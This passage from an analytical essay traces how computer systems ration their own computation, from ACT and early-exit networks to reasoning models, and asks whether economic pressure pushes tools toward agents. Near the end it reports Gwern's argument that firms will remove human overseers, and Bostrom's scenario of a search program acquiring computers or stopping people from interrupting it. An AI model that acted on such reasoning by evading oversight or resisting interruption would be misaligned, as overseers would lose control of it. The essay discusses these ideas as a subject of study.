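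Adaptive Computation Time hardly changed the error on real data, where the task was to predict the next character in Wikipedia text. The networks took few extra steps, mostly at the spaces between words and at punctuation. They took none on ID numbers, which were hard to predict, and this was the right allocation because more computation cannot help predict a random digit.

ACT lets a network make more than one update per item and lets the number vary. Fojo, Campos and Giró-i-Nieto (2018) separated these effects in *Comparing Fixed and Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* by testing a network that repeats every input a fixed number of times. With two repetitions it learned parity in 22,000 training steps, compared with 53,000 for the best ACT network, which averaged 1.81 repetitions. Three fixed repetitions were enough for addition, while the ACT networks that solved it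 averaged more than five.

Someone has to choose the fixed number of repetitions for each task, since two were too few for addition, but someone has to choose τ for each task too. On these two tasks, ACT therefore seems to have helped because it did more computation, rather than because it decided how much to do.

Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, tried to fix ACT, which they called "notably unstable". Their network outputs the probability of halting at each step, given that it has not already halted. If these probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 1, the network halts at the first step with probability 0.2, at the second with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and at the third with probability 0.4. Training weights the error at each step by the probability of halting there. It also pulls the halting probabilities towards a distribution with a preset average number of steps, which is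 easier to choose than τ, the weight on ACT's penalty for each step.

PonderNet was more accurate than ACT on parity and used less computation. In a harder test, the researchers trained both networks on lists with up to 48 nonzero entries, then tested them on lists with 49 to 96. PonderNet increased its computation from about three steps to five and was almost always right, while ACT did no better than guessing. On a set of 20 question-answering tasks, PonderNet was about as accurate as a similar network that used ACT, but took 1,658 steps instead of 10,161. These were small research problems, and the paper does not compare PonderNet with a fixed number of repetitions chosen for each task.

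### Exits partway through a network

An image classifier can also stop early if its designers add outputs partway through the network. *BranchyNet* (Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung, 2017) added one or two of these early exits to three well-known image classifiers. Each exit estimates the probability of every category, and the network stops if the entropy of these probabilities, a measure of uncertainty, is below a threshold. With two categories, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.06, while 0.6 and 0.4 have an entropy of 0.67. With a threshold of 0.3, the network would stop on the first input and send the second to later layers.

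| Network | Inputs that stopped at the first exit | Speedup on an ordinary processor | Speedup on a graphics processor | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 94% | 5.4 times | 4.7 times | 99.2%, 99.3% |
| AlexNet, small photographs | 66% | 1.5 times | 2.4 times | 78.4%, 79.2% |
| ResNet, small photographs | 42% | 1.9 times | 1.9 times | 80.7%, 79.2% |

These are actual running times, including the time spent on the exits. The exit thresholds are a compiled control rule, like the face detector's thresholds.

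Exits can also make the rest of a network worse. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Scale Dense Networks for Resource Efficient Image Classification*, found that adding a single exit to a ResNet could reduce the accuracy of its final output by up to 7 percent. They thought training had adapted the early layers to the exit at the expense of the later ones. Their design, MSDNet, mostly avoids the problem by giving later layers direct access to the results of all earlier ones. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, it needed a third to half as many operations as DenseNets, which are efficient networks, to reach the same accuracy.

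Viola and Jones's work and the computation needed to run classifiers at large scale both helped motivate MSDNet. Huang, Chen and their colleagues calculated that an extra tenth of a second per image would add 3,170 years of processor time for a search engine with a trillion images. A company in that position had a strong incentive to use less computation on easy images. But the comparison of MSDNet with DenseNets counts arithmetic operations, and fewer operations do not always mean less time.

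### Thirty-two inputs at a time

BranchyNet's speedups are for one input at a time. Large services usually process inputs in batches, because a graphics processor (GPU) can do the same arithmetic on many inputs at once and load each layer's weights only once per batch.

Suppose each input can stop early with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and that stopping early saves half the computation. Processing the inputs one at a time saves 45 percent on average. If they are processed in batches of 32 that must stay together, a batch can stop early only when all its inputs can, which happens with probability 0.9³², or about 3 percent, so the average saving falls below 2 percent. Even if each input could stop early 99 percent of the time, more than a quarter of the batches would run to the end.

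Teerapittayanon and colleagues tested one input at a time because they were interested in real-time applications. They acknowledged that every input in a batch must exit before the next batch can start.

The program could instead remove finished inputs and continue with a smaller batch, but this may save little time. A GPU often takes much longer to load the weights than to do the arithmetic (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026, *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching*). Below a certain batch size, it therefore takes almost as long to process a few inputs as many.

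If 31 inputs in a batch of 32 need the next layer, running it on the remaining input too takes almost no extra time, so even an ideal controller would gain little by stopping that input alone. The face detector avoided this problem because it ran on an ordinary processor and could drop each window separately.

### Evidence of use in products

Voice assistants were one possible use for these networks. *Fast Intent Classification for Spoken Language Understanding* (2019) applied BranchyNet's method to identifying what a speaker is asking for, but its publication is not evidence that any product used the method.

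The best evidence about products is indirect. *Apparate* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) presents a system for running networks with early exits and lists the practical problems that were "limiting adoption". The exits take up GPU memory and slow down the inputs that cannot use them. With BranchyNet, those inputs took 22 percent longer.

The thresholds also go out of date as the inputs change. In the researchers' tests, setting them only once reduced accuracy by 8 to 15 percent compared with continual tuning, while operators generally reject losses above 1 or 2 percent. An operator may not notice the loss, because when the network stops early on an input, there is no answer from the full network to compare against.

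Apparate releases the early answer to the user but still runs every input through the whole network, so it can check the early answers and adjust the thresholds. This reduced the median waiting time for image classification by 40 to 92 percent but saved no computation. The system uses a fixed policy for how much to compute and a compiled control rule for when to answer.

"Limiting adoption" suggests that early exits were uncommon in products at the end of 2023, seven years after Graves's paper, though some people may have used them.

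### Early exit in 2025 and 2026

Research on early exit has since moved to language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and normally run every layer for each token. With early exit, a model can skip the later layers for some tokens. Reasoning models instead vary how many tokens they write before answering.

Early exit creates a problem in language models that it does not create in image classifiers. At every layer, each new token uses stored results from the tokens before it. If an earlier token skipped some layers, its results for those layers are missing, and the program has to compute or approximate them. *River-LLM* (2026) estimates that early exit could make a small model, Llama3.2 1B, up to 3.3 times faster, but identifies the missing results as a critical bottleneck.

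Metareasoning overhead is also higher than in the face detector. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) explains that checking whether the network has settled on a token requires computing which token it would produce at that point, which takes a large matrix multiplication.

Newer models also seem to have less computation that can be skipped. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, measured how many layers a controller could skip if it already knew how closely each layer's output matched the final one. They allowed an accuracy loss of about 5 percentage points. The table shows the share of layers skipped on two tests.

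| Model | General knowledge questions | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B (2023) | 4.7% | 2.1% |
| Llama3-8B (2024) | 0.2% | 0.04% |
| Qwen3-8B (2025) | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b (2025) | 7.3% | 4.5% |

Wei and colleagues attribute the decline to better training, which leaves fewer layers redundant. But gpt-oss-20b is an exception, and they found more potential for early exit in larger models. They tested the models without adapting them, and acknowledge that retraining or adding exits can help. *FlexEE* (2026), a method built for early exit, ran an average of 26.2 of Llama3-8B's 32 layers. Its advantage shrinks as the batch grows, so it is intended for personal devices that handle one request at a time.

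Looped language models are closer to Graves's original idea. They run the same block of layers several times, and the number of loops can vary from token to token. Since every loop uses the same weights, a token on its first loop can share a batch with a token on its third. Schwethelm and colleagues used this to keep batches full by replacing each token that stops with a new one. Their program makes each exit decision one loop in advance, so it can prepare the next batch while the GPU is still processing the current one.

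On two looped models, the method produced 1.3 to 1.5 times as much text per second as running every token for the maximum number of loops. That was 83 to 99 percent of the estimated maximum speedup from early exit, so batching was no longer the main obstacle. The researchers used a single GPU and exit decisions recorded beforehand, and did not test features that commercial services rely on, such as running a model across several GPUs. They expect further speedups to depend mainly on models that can stop earlier without losing accuracy.

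## Why the explicit controllers were not adopted: the explanations compared

Most systems that reached ordinary users vary how much they compute using rules fixed in advance, as Viola and Jones's face detector does. The table compares these systems with the prototypes that estimated the value of computing while they ran.

| System | What the control decides | Class of control | Deployed | What people use instead |
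|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protos | When to stop calculating and treat | Explicit | No | Faster exact inference |
| Intellipath | Which feature a pathologist should check | Fixed policy for its own inference | Yes | |
| Vista-II | What to display, when to update | Compiled rule | Yes | |
| MGSS*, Baum and Smith's program | Which Othello position to expand | Explicit | No | Alpha-beta with rules like ProbCut |
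| Hay and colleagues' version of Pachi | Which simulation to run, when to stop | Explicit | No | Rules like UCT, stopping thresholds |
| KataGo, Leela Chess Zero | How long to search | Compiled rule | Yes | |
| Learned restarts | When to abandon a solver's run | Compiled rule | No | Simpler restart rules |
| Glucose's restarts | When to abandon a solver's run | Compiled rule | Yes | |
| SATzilla | Which solver to run | Close to explicit | In competitions | Single solvers |
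| Database planners | Which plan to run | Close to explicit | Yes | |
| Database planners | When to stop planning | Compiled rule | Yes | |
| PostgreSQL's JIT threshold | Whether to compile a query | Compiled rule | Yes | Fixed policy, off by default since 2026 |
| Continual computation | What to compute in idle time | Explicit | None known | Loading programs early, based on past use |
| Viola-Jones face detector | When to drop a window | Compiled rule | Yes | Deep networks |
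| ACT, PonderNet | How many updates to make | Compiled rule | None known | A fixed number of steps |
| Early-exit classifiers | When to stop partway through | Compiled rule | Little evidence | The whole network |

No explicit controller in the table is known to have reached routine use. Database planners came closest because they estimate how long each plan would take for a given query, but they stop planning at a preset limit.

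### The break-even condition

An explicit controller saves time on average when the time it is expected to save per problem exceeds the time its metareasoning takes. Suppose control would save 2 seconds on one problem in ten and nothing on the rest. The expected saving is 0.2 seconds per problem, so a controller that takes 0.3 seconds on every problem slows the program down on average, even if it never makes a mistake.

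The condition is stricter when a compiled control rule is available. If a rule with almost no overhead already saves 0.15 of the 0.2 seconds, an explicit controller must take less than 0.05 seconds to do better, even if its decisions save the full 0.2 seconds.

The metareasoning gap limits how much any controller can save. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, Kolobov, Kamar and Horvitz, 2015) introduced the term and measured the gap as the expected cost of following a simple starting plan divided by the expected cost under ideal control. Because ideal control is too hard to compute, the paper divided instead by the cost of following a perfect plan, with no cost for planning. The result is an upper bound on the gap, because planning can only add to the cost.

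In Lin's experiments, a simulated agent crosses a 100-by-100 grid to reach a goal while winds push it around. At each step it either makes the move its current plan recommends or spends the step improving the plan. The controller assumes that the next round of planning will improve the plan by no more than the last round did. It then estimates whether another round is likely to change the recommended move and how much that would reduce the total cost.

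| Test | Cost with starting plan | Cost with perfect plan | Gap, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winds, various costs of planning | 1,089 | 103.9 | 10.5 |
| Winds, various costs of moving | 767.3 | 68.1 | 11.3 |
| Very high costs in the starting square | 979 | 113.5 | 8.6 |
| Wind moves the agent while it plans | 251.4 | 66 | 3.8 |
| Same, with a helpful wind along one edge | 119.4 | 66 | 1.8 |

In the first two tests, the controller beat the alternatives at every setting, including programs that planned for a fixed number of rounds tuned to the test. In the third, it quickly left the starting square, where spending time carried a high penalty, and planned elsewhere. A program that did all its planning at the start performed very badly.

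The controller gained little in the fourth test. The wind carried the agent away from the goal while it planned, so planning for one to three rounds at the start and then moving was close to the best possible policy. The controller did well in many runs, but sometimes it planned for too long and drifted into squares it had never seen, where it had to plan again. It did much better with the helpful wind, although the gap was only half as large. Lin measured the gap at the starting square, and the helpful wind had made it larger at many other squares. The gap at the start therefore does not reliably predict how well a controller will do.

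Lin also tried estimating the value of several rounds of planning at once, which should have corrected the single-step assumption. This made the results worse because each prediction depended on the one before, so errors accumulated.

### How much time to spend on control

Horvitz and Breese asked how a program should split its time between metareasoning and solving the problem when metareasoning makes the solving faster. They also included in the total a small constant time for working out the split.

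Suppose the program approaches a complete answer at a rate k, so that reaching a fraction f of the answer's full value takes −ln(1 − f)/k seconds. Each second of metareasoning raises k by an amount l. If k₀ is the starting rate and t is the time spent on metareasoning, the total is shortest when

(k₀ + l·t)² = −l · ln(1 − f)

With k₀ = 0.1, l = 0.05 and a target of 95 percent, the program would need 30 seconds without metareasoning. The best split is 5.7 seconds of metareasoning and 7.7 seconds of solving, about 13.5 seconds in total, so metareasoning should get more than 40 percent of the time in this case.

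Suppose someone finds a base algorithm that starts five times faster, with k₀ = 0.5. It reaches the target in 6 seconds without metareasoning. One second of metareasoning would cut the solving time to about 5.4 seconds but raise the total to about 6.4 seconds, so the ideal amount is zero.

Horvitz and Breese also calculated how much the stopping time matters, using the smooth curve from Horvitz's earlier example. With k = 0.1, doubling the penalty for delay from 0.04 to 0.08 per second shortens the ideal run from 9.16 seconds to 2.23 and lowers the net value from 0.23 to 0.02. A program that still ran for 9.16 seconds would end at about −0.13, worse than acting at once. In their example, calculating the best stopping time takes a hundredth of a second.

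### Metareasoning overhead

Theoretical results strongly support the overhead explanation. Conitzer and Sandholm (2003), in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, proved that dividing computation time among several anytime algorithms, each working on its own problem, is NP-complete. Lin proved that ideal control of a planner is at most polynomially harder than planning. But setting up the control problem may require running the planner to completion, by which point controlling it is no longer useful.

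Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, argues that where the base-level program is already good, perfect metareasoning will probably do worse than none, because it reaches the same answer with more work. Some metareasoning can do better than both perfect metareasoning and none. Sezener compares this to training a neural network, where many rough adjustments usually work better than a few exact ones that take much longer to calculate.

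Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2024), in *Stop! Planner Time*, measured the overhead of one part of metareasoning, evaluating the current plan. They tested controllers on two simulated tasks, steering a vessel to sunken treasure and driving around a race track. Evaluating the plan accurately at every step increased computation by 50 to 100 percent. If the only benefit is less computation, a controller with that overhead must skip between a third and a half of the planning to break even. In the treasure task, the controller with that overhead learned to stop planning almost immediately.

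A controller with less overhead estimated the plan's quality from the midpoint of an upper and a lower bound, much as Protos did, and was often wrong early on. The controller with the lowest average cost in both tasks never checked the plan. Budd and colleagues trained a neural network on hundreds of thousands of practice steps to decide whether to continue planning, using simple features such as how much work the planner had done. Because the network is fixed before use, it is a compiled control rule, so the researchers reduced the overhead by giving up the explicit calculation.

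But overhead cannot explain every case. Protos evaluated only a short formula before subproblems that took 12 seconds each, and Baum and Smith's program won timed Othello games in which the time limit covered all its calculations. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2018) report that their method for selecting computations was useful in an emergency-management scenario even after they counted the overhead. Budd and colleagues object that this method needs exact knowledge of how each computation will change the state of the reasoning, which a practical planner does not have.

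Overhead is therefore most serious when each base-level step is quick, such as examining one Othello position or running one layer of a network. Where a step takes seconds, something other than overhead must have kept systems from using explicit control.

### Compiled rules left little to gain

The best candidate explanation is that simple rules already provided most of the benefit. Protos gained about 0.10 in expected utility over a complete calculation, but only 0.01 over a plain threshold rule. In Othello, Multi-ProbCut made Logistello as strong as a full-depth search given 25 times as much time. For logic solvers, a fixed cutoff removed most of the wasted time before any prediction began.

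The break-even condition favors compiled rules because their tuning time is spread over every run. If an engineer uses 1,000 hours of computer time to tune a threshold in a program that then runs a billion times, the tuning amounts to less than 4 milliseconds per run. An explicit controller has to repeat its computation on every problem.

Sometimes a fixed policy is already close to ideal, so an explicit controller would add almost nothing. *Computational rationality* (Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum, 2015), a review of work on minds and machines, describes a decision-maker that chooses between two options by imagining possible outcomes. Each extra outcome improves the choice but delays the next decision. When imagining is slow and most gains and losses are small, the best policy for many decisions is to imagine only one outcome.

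The best counterexamples come from logic solvers. Kautz and colleagues used learned predictions to save 20 to 50 percent of the steps needed with the best fixed cutoff, and SATzilla was more than three times as fast as its best component on random formulas. In Lin's wind tests, tuning a fixed amount of planning also left a large possible gain unrealized. Some benefit was therefore available, but solver developers still chose simpler methods. SATzilla's complexity, its need for training on similar formulas and the competition's rules against portfolios are more likely reasons for that choice than a lack of benefit.

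Compiled rules also fail when conditions change. Gershman and colleagues describe the same weakness in animals. A moderately trained animal will stop working for a food that has made it ill, but one trained for very long will keep working out of habit. PostgreSQL's JIT threshold failed in a similar way on partitioned tables, and its developers turned the feature off instead of building a controller to estimate compile time.

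### Unknown performance profiles and costs of delay

PostgreSQL is also the best evidence that missing information matters. Vondra justified the change by saying that the database has no reliable estimate of how long compiling will take, and an explicit controller would have needed the same estimate.

A controller needs estimates of how the result will improve with more computation and how much each second of delay reduces its value. Budd and colleagues found both hard to supply. They note that real algorithms rarely improve along the smooth curves of the textbook examples. In the treasure task, the plan may hardly improve for a while and then jump when the planner finds a better treasure. Lin's controller predicts the next improvement from the last one. On these tasks the planner nearly always needed more than one round to find any plan, so a controller like Lin's would predict no improvement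 after the first round and stop.

The penalty for delay mattered as much. In the treasure task, Budd and colleagues' controller did worse when they withheld facts about the problem, including the penalty for thinking, than when they removed any other part of the method. Without those facts, it could only learn a policy that suited the average problem. Protos's recommendation also depended on the penalty for delay, and it reversed when Horvitz doubled one rate of loss. Graves had to choose ACT's time penalty by hand.

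Games are the strongest counterexample to the missing-information explanation. The clock fixes the value of time, and programmers can collect as many performance profiles as they want through self-play. Hay and colleagues found a good cost per simulation by experiment. Explicit controllers still lost out to thresholds in Othello and Go. Missing information also harms compiled rules, so it better explains fixed policies, like PostgreSQL's current default, than the success of thresholds.

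### Faster machines and better algorithms

Some of the problems went away as algorithms improved. The calculation that Protos had to interrupt took about 29 minutes, and a better exact algorithm did it in a quarter of a second on similar hardware. Budd and colleagues point out that a program can ignore the resources it spends on computing when they are negligible next to those it spends on acting, or when it can do all its planning beforehand.

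Under Horvitz and Breese's formula, better algorithms and faster machines affect metareasoning differently. In the example above, a base algorithm that started five times faster reduced the ideal amount of metareasoning to zero. A machine that is five times faster speeds up metareasoning as well, so the ideal split stays the same, with over 40 percent of the time spent on control, but the saving shrinks from 16.5 seconds to 3.3. A controller may therefore still be worthwhile by the formula but save too little time for anyone to notice.

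But people give faster machines harder problems. The winner of the 2025 SAT Competition's main track left 73 of 400 formulas unsolved, and a Go program can always benefit from more simulations. Computation was still scarce in both fields after decades of progress, yet neither adopted explicit controllers. This explanation fits belief networks of ALARM's size well but search poorly.

### Predictable response times

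A program that controls its own computing time is harder to plan around. Suppose a shop's web page needs the results of 20 queries, and one query in 100 takes 3 seconds while the rest are almost instant. The chance that at least one of the 20 is slow is 1 − 0.99²⁰, so about 18 percent of pages will take 3 seconds to load. An engineer might accept a slower average to avoid these delays.

Vondra noted that the JIT threshold made query times hard to predict, since a few extra rows could suddenly make a query much slower. Protos was also hard to predict, because a more urgent case sometimes made it compute for longer. Large services that run neural networks in batches also benefit when every input goes through the same number of layers.

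No developer in these cases gave predictability as a reason for rejecting an explicit controller, so its influence is only inferred. There are also good reasons to doubt that it was decisive. Go programs vary their time from move to move, and users of logic solvers accept run times that differ by factors of thousands. Developers who need a guarantee can add a time limit to any method, as SQL Server's developers did with their limit on planning tasks. Predictability may favour a simple limit, but an explicit controller can work within one.

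### Obstacles outside computation

A controller also has to save enough computer time to justify the cost of building it. If it saves 0.05 seconds on each of 1,000 problems a day, it saves about five hours a year, and few companies would pay a programmer for several months to get that. At a billion problems a day, the same controller would save more than a year and a half of computer time every day.

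In medicine, getting accurate information was usually a bigger difficulty than computation. Pathologists who used Pathfinder probably often misread the tissue, and its designers had spent months collecting one expert's probabilities and preferences. Protos would also have needed probabilities and preferences from doctors, along with estimates of how fast each patient was getting worse.

The market for AI was also poor. In the interview *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017) gives his account of why the expert-system industry collapsed in the late 1980s. Companies asked specialists to describe their reasoning and wrote it down as if-then rules. As the rules multiplied, the programs counted the same evidence more than once and assigned too much certainty to their conclusions. Customers also had to buy special computers that did not work with their other systems, and hire programmers who knew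 an unusual language. Russell recalls a 1993 dinner where people from Wall Street treated AI as a failed field that no longer existed.

Horvitz built Protos during those years, when few companies probably wanted a more elaborate kind of expert system, although Russell does not connect the collapse with metareasoning. Intellipath went on sale in 1988 and found about 200 users, which is evidence against giving the timing too much weight.

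Obstacles outside computation explain the medical cases much better than the others. The main counterexamples are Othello programs, logic solvers and databases. Their developers could test a change in hours, needed no expert's opinions, and cared a great deal about speed, but they still mostly chose compiled rules over explicit controllers.

### What the researchers said later

Gershman and colleagues, including Horvitz, counted policies as metareasoning even when they were computed offline. By that definition, ProbCut and the face detector are successes for the theory.

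The review lists research on metareasoning in inference, theorem proving and search. It also names IBM's Watson, which played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and Google's self-driving car among systems that must ration their computation. But its worked example of a program that calculates whether to keep computing comes from Horvitz and Rutledge's 1991 paper and shows a session with a respiratory patient, so the clearest demonstration was still the original prototype. The review concludes that a real unifying theory "remains mostly a promise for the future".

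By then psychologists had taken up these ideas. A 2015 workshop, *Bounded Optimality and Rational Metareasoning*, brought computer scientists together with psychologists and neuroscientists who wanted to know how the mind achieves so much with so little computation. The psychologists and neuroscientists are trying to explain a controller that already exists, so they do not need it to outperform a threshold set by an engineer.

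Russell still counted rational metareasoning among the work he was most proud of. In the interview he says it controlled game search with very good results "without even designing an algorithm". He contrasts it with the highly engineered methods that games normally require, where a program for two players does not work for three and adding dice means starting again. People learn chess and backgammon without an engineer giving them a new method for each game, and Russell thinks a general way of choosing computations would explain how.

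Russell's other contribution, bounded optimality, does not require explicit controllers. Russell and Subramanian (1995) argued in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that taking perfect rationality as the foundation of AI left a wide gap between theory and practice. They defined a bounded-optimal program as the best one that can run on a given machine in a given kind of environment. Such a program need not calculate the value of its computations. If a program that uses a threshold plays better Othello than one that calculates those values on the same computer, the program with the threshold is closer to bounded optimality.

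The definition also suggests why generality did not lead developers to adopt explicit metareasoning, though Russell does not make this argument. Edax only plays Othello, and its developers can tune it for that game over many years, so they gain nothing if a method works equally well for backgammon. Explicit control would have a larger advantage in a program that handles too many kinds of problems for anyone to tune a rule for each.

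## What the record says about economic pressure toward self-directing computation

Developers of databases, game programs and logic solvers competed on speed, and nearly all of them preferred fixed rules to controllers that estimate the value of each computation. Their choice bears on the wider claim that competition pushes capable AI tools toward self-directing computation, in which a system chooses what to compute and for how long.

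Some people worried about dangerous AI had proposed building only tool AIs, which return information for people to act on. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016 and updated since, argues that agent AIs, which select and take actions themselves, would displace tool AIs because of economic pressure.

Speed is one source of economic pressure toward self-directing computation. If a human overseer takes up half the time a trading firm spends on each decision, even an infinitely fast program for the rest could only double the firm's speed, so the firm has a strong reason to remove the overseer.

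The other reason, Gwern argues, is that the methods used to train a program to choose actions can also train it to choose which parts of an input to examine, how long to compute and which data to learn from. This would make an agent more intelligent than a tool, as well as faster to use.

The economic argument is that competition favours programs that choose how much to compute on each problem. Problems differ in difficulty, so these programs would do better than programs that always compute the same amount, and the improvement would be worth more than the cost of choosing.

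### Difficulty varies, and adjusting to it usually pays

The earlier cases strongly support the claim that problems differ in how much computation they need. A face detector can reject most windows of a photograph after checking a few features, and one run of a logic solver can take thousands of times longer than another on the same formula. But once a better algorithm could update the ALARM medical network in a quarter of a second, the differences between patients no longer mattered. Recent language models are another exception, because they have few layers that a controller could skip.

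Adjusting the computation to the problem also helped in most fields, including Othello and logic solving. Gwern adds an example from statistics, where researchers who check a trial's results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the sample that a fixed-size trial needs.

A well-chosen fixed amount of computation is harder to beat than Gwern's essay suggests. Gwern predicts that image classifiers with adaptive computation will be faster, at a given accuracy, than classifiers that always do the same amount. But stopping early on easy images saves little when a graphics processor handles images in batches, and a network that repeated its computation a fixed number of times learned parity in fewer training steps than one with adaptive computation time.

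### What a query has to cost before control pays

Gwern gives what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can always match a tool. An agent can choose not to act, so it has every option a tool has and more. The proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful.

It also leaves out the time needed to consider the extra options. A program that checks before every step whether to continue spends time on the check, even if it always continues. Under Russell and Subramanian's definition of bounded optimality, a program without the check can therefore be the better one on a machine of limited speed.

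Gwern concedes that adaptive methods are harder to implement and can need much more computation to train. But Gwern expects their advantage to grow as hardware and datasets get bigger and tasks become harder and more valuable. The economic argument therefore depends on how much each query costs.

Suppose a service answers a million queries a day, and a better controller would save 30 percent of the computation. The controller costs $100,000 to build and uses $0.000005 of computation per query.

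| Computation per query | Daily bill | Saved by control | Cost of running the controller | Net saving per day | Time to repay $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.00001 | $10 | $3 | $5 | −$2 | Never |
| $0.01 | $10,000 | $3,000 | $5 | $2,995 | 33 days |

In the first row, even a controller that used no computation would take 91 years to recover its cost. An engineer could set a threshold in an afternoon for $300, and it would recover that cost in 100 days.

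Most database queries belong in the first row. If a processor core costs 3.6 cents an hour, $0.00001 buys a full second of it, far more than an ordinary lookup needs. Developers would reject an explicit controller in such cases however strong the competition, so the lack of one is weak evidence about competitive pressure.

Problems that need a lot of computation are a better test. A solver that runs for an hour on a hard formula uses thousands of times as much computation as a lookup, and a Go program uses all the time it has. Explicit controllers lost out on these problems too, mostly because compiled control rules already saved much of the computation that could be saved.

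### What competition selected

SATzilla won medals with self-directing computation until the SAT Competition's organisers restricted programs like it, but most users kept running a single solver.

PostgreSQL's developers replaced their rule for deciding when to compile queries with a fixed policy of not compiling them, the opposite of what economic pressure toward self-directing computation should produce. The largest cloud providers had already done the same, even though they run databases for many customers and so had more reason than most to want a good rule.

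In other products, computation was too small a part of the work for its control to matter. If a pathologist spends ten minutes at the microscope and the program calculates for ten seconds, eliminating the calculation would save less than 2 percent of the time. Firms therefore have little reason to improve the program's control of its own computation, although the same arithmetic leads Gwern to expect them to remove human overseers.

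### Whether a threshold counts as self-direction

A defender of the argument can reply that compiled control rules already count as self-direction, since the essay's own examples include adaptive computation time and BranchyNet, whose stopping rules are fixed before use. By that standard, the record contains many confirmations, including the face detector in Apple's first developer tools, the restart rule in Glucose and the time management of Go programs.

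Gwern also cites a result about queues that favours simple rules. If each customer looks at two queues picked at random and joins the shorter one, the longest waits are much shorter than if each joins one queue at random. Looking at three or more adds much less, because most of the benefit comes from having any choice at all. For the same reason, a crude threshold could leave little for an explicit controller to gain.

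In a talk quoted in the essay, Jeff Dean of Google Brain said programmers could also use learning "Anywhere We're Using Heuristics To Make a Decision!" His examples included compilers, network software and operating systems. Dean expected learned rules to replace hand-written ones, but a learned rule that is fixed before use is still a compiled rule.

The counter-reply is that using a threshold does not make a program an agent. The face detector compares a score with a number its designers chose, and it cannot revise that number or try another method. When PostgreSQL's threshold failed, people had to find the fault and change the default. If comparing two numbers were enough to make a program an agent, nearly all software would have been agents for decades, and the prediction that tools will become agents would not predict anything.

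The compiled rules are good evidence that competition rewards programs for varying their computation, but they are no evidence that it rewards programs for setting their own aims, because an engineer chose each rule's purpose.

### Controlling computation without goals in the world

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this distinction precise in his defense of tools. In the passages Gwern quotes, he describes software as working in two steps. The program first calculates which action would score best on some measure. Then a tool displays the result in a form people can use, whereas an agent carries out the action. His example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores several routes and shows the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it. He says programmers can separate the two steps in most or all modern software.

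Self-directing computation belongs entirely to the first step. A route planner that set its own computing time, spending a tenth of a second on a short trip and ten seconds on a long one, and then showed the driver a map would still be a tool. The deployed systems in this record fit that description. KataGo varies the length of its search and then reports a move, and a database varies its planning and then returns the requested data.

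Gwern answers that tools influence the world through the people who use them. Drivers who follow a map's advice change the traffic, and the company behind the map measures how people respond and adjusts the product to increase use. That is a good reason to doubt that Google Maps is a pure tool, but the feedback comes from users' behaviour and the company's experiments, and it would occur even if the program computed for exactly one second on every route.

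Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which Gwern also quotes, raises a more serious objection. Bostrom imagines software that plans its own search for a solution. If the search is powerful enough, the best plan it finds might begin with acquiring more computers or stopping people from interrupting it. The program's control over its own computation would then have led to harmful action, even though no one gave it a goal in the outside world.

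For that to happen, the program's options must include actions outside its own calculation, and its search must be able to find plans that use them. A rule that can only continue or stop meets neither condition. The controllers in Protos and MGSS* also met neither, since they chose only among steps of a fixed algorithm.

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), in Gwern's summary, accepts that agency has benefits and that developers increasingly use reinforcement learning, but still expects tools for narrow domains to win in the market. The systems built before large language models mostly support this expectation, since rules tuned for one kind of problem beat a general method of choosing computations. They are weaker evidence about a product that has to answer any question a user types.

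### How a language model learns when to stop

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. According to OpenAI's developer guide, its models may write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 300 tokens cost $0.003 and 30,000 cost $0.30, so a hard question can cost a hundred times as much as an easy one. These queries belong in the second row of the table above or beyond it.

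Such a model can vary the length of its reasoning without a separate controller. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, including a marker that ends the reasoning. The same computation that produces each word therefore also determines when the reasoning stops.

Reinforcement learning can teach a model when to stop. Developers have the model write many answers to practice problems, score each one, and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For example, a correct answer might earn 1 point, with 0.1 subtracted for every 1,000 tokens.

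| Question | Reasoning length | Chance of a correct answer | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 tokens | 98% | 0.97 |
| Easy | 2,000 tokens | 99% | 0.79 |
| Hard | 100 tokens | 10% | 0.09 |
| Hard | 2,000 tokens | 70% | 0.50 |

Training on these scores makes the model more likely to reason briefly on questions that resemble the easy one and at length on questions that resemble the hard one. Nobody has to write down a performance profile or identify the features that make a question difficult. This removes two obstacles that earlier controllers faced, because metareasoning adds almost no overhead and one model can learn the pattern across thousands of kinds of problem.

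In the terms used for earlier systems, the result of this training is a compiled control rule, because it is fixed before anyone uses the model. It is far more flexible than a threshold, since it can respond to anything in the question and the reasoning so far. A model may also write in its reasoning that an answer needs checking, then check it. That comes closer to explicit metareasoning, although the model does not calculate whether the expected benefit of checking exceeds the time and computation required.

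Someone still has to set the penalty per token, as with adaptive computation time. Gwern notes that the right penalty depends on the price of graphics processors and on what the results are worth to people.

### Training on the value of computation

De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, took the scoring rule directly from Russell and Wefald's value of computation. For a question x with correct answer y, the score of a chain of reasoning z is

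score = ln p(y | z, x) − ln p(y | x) − 0.1 · ln(length of z)

The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raises the probability of a correct answer. The last term is the cost of the tokens.

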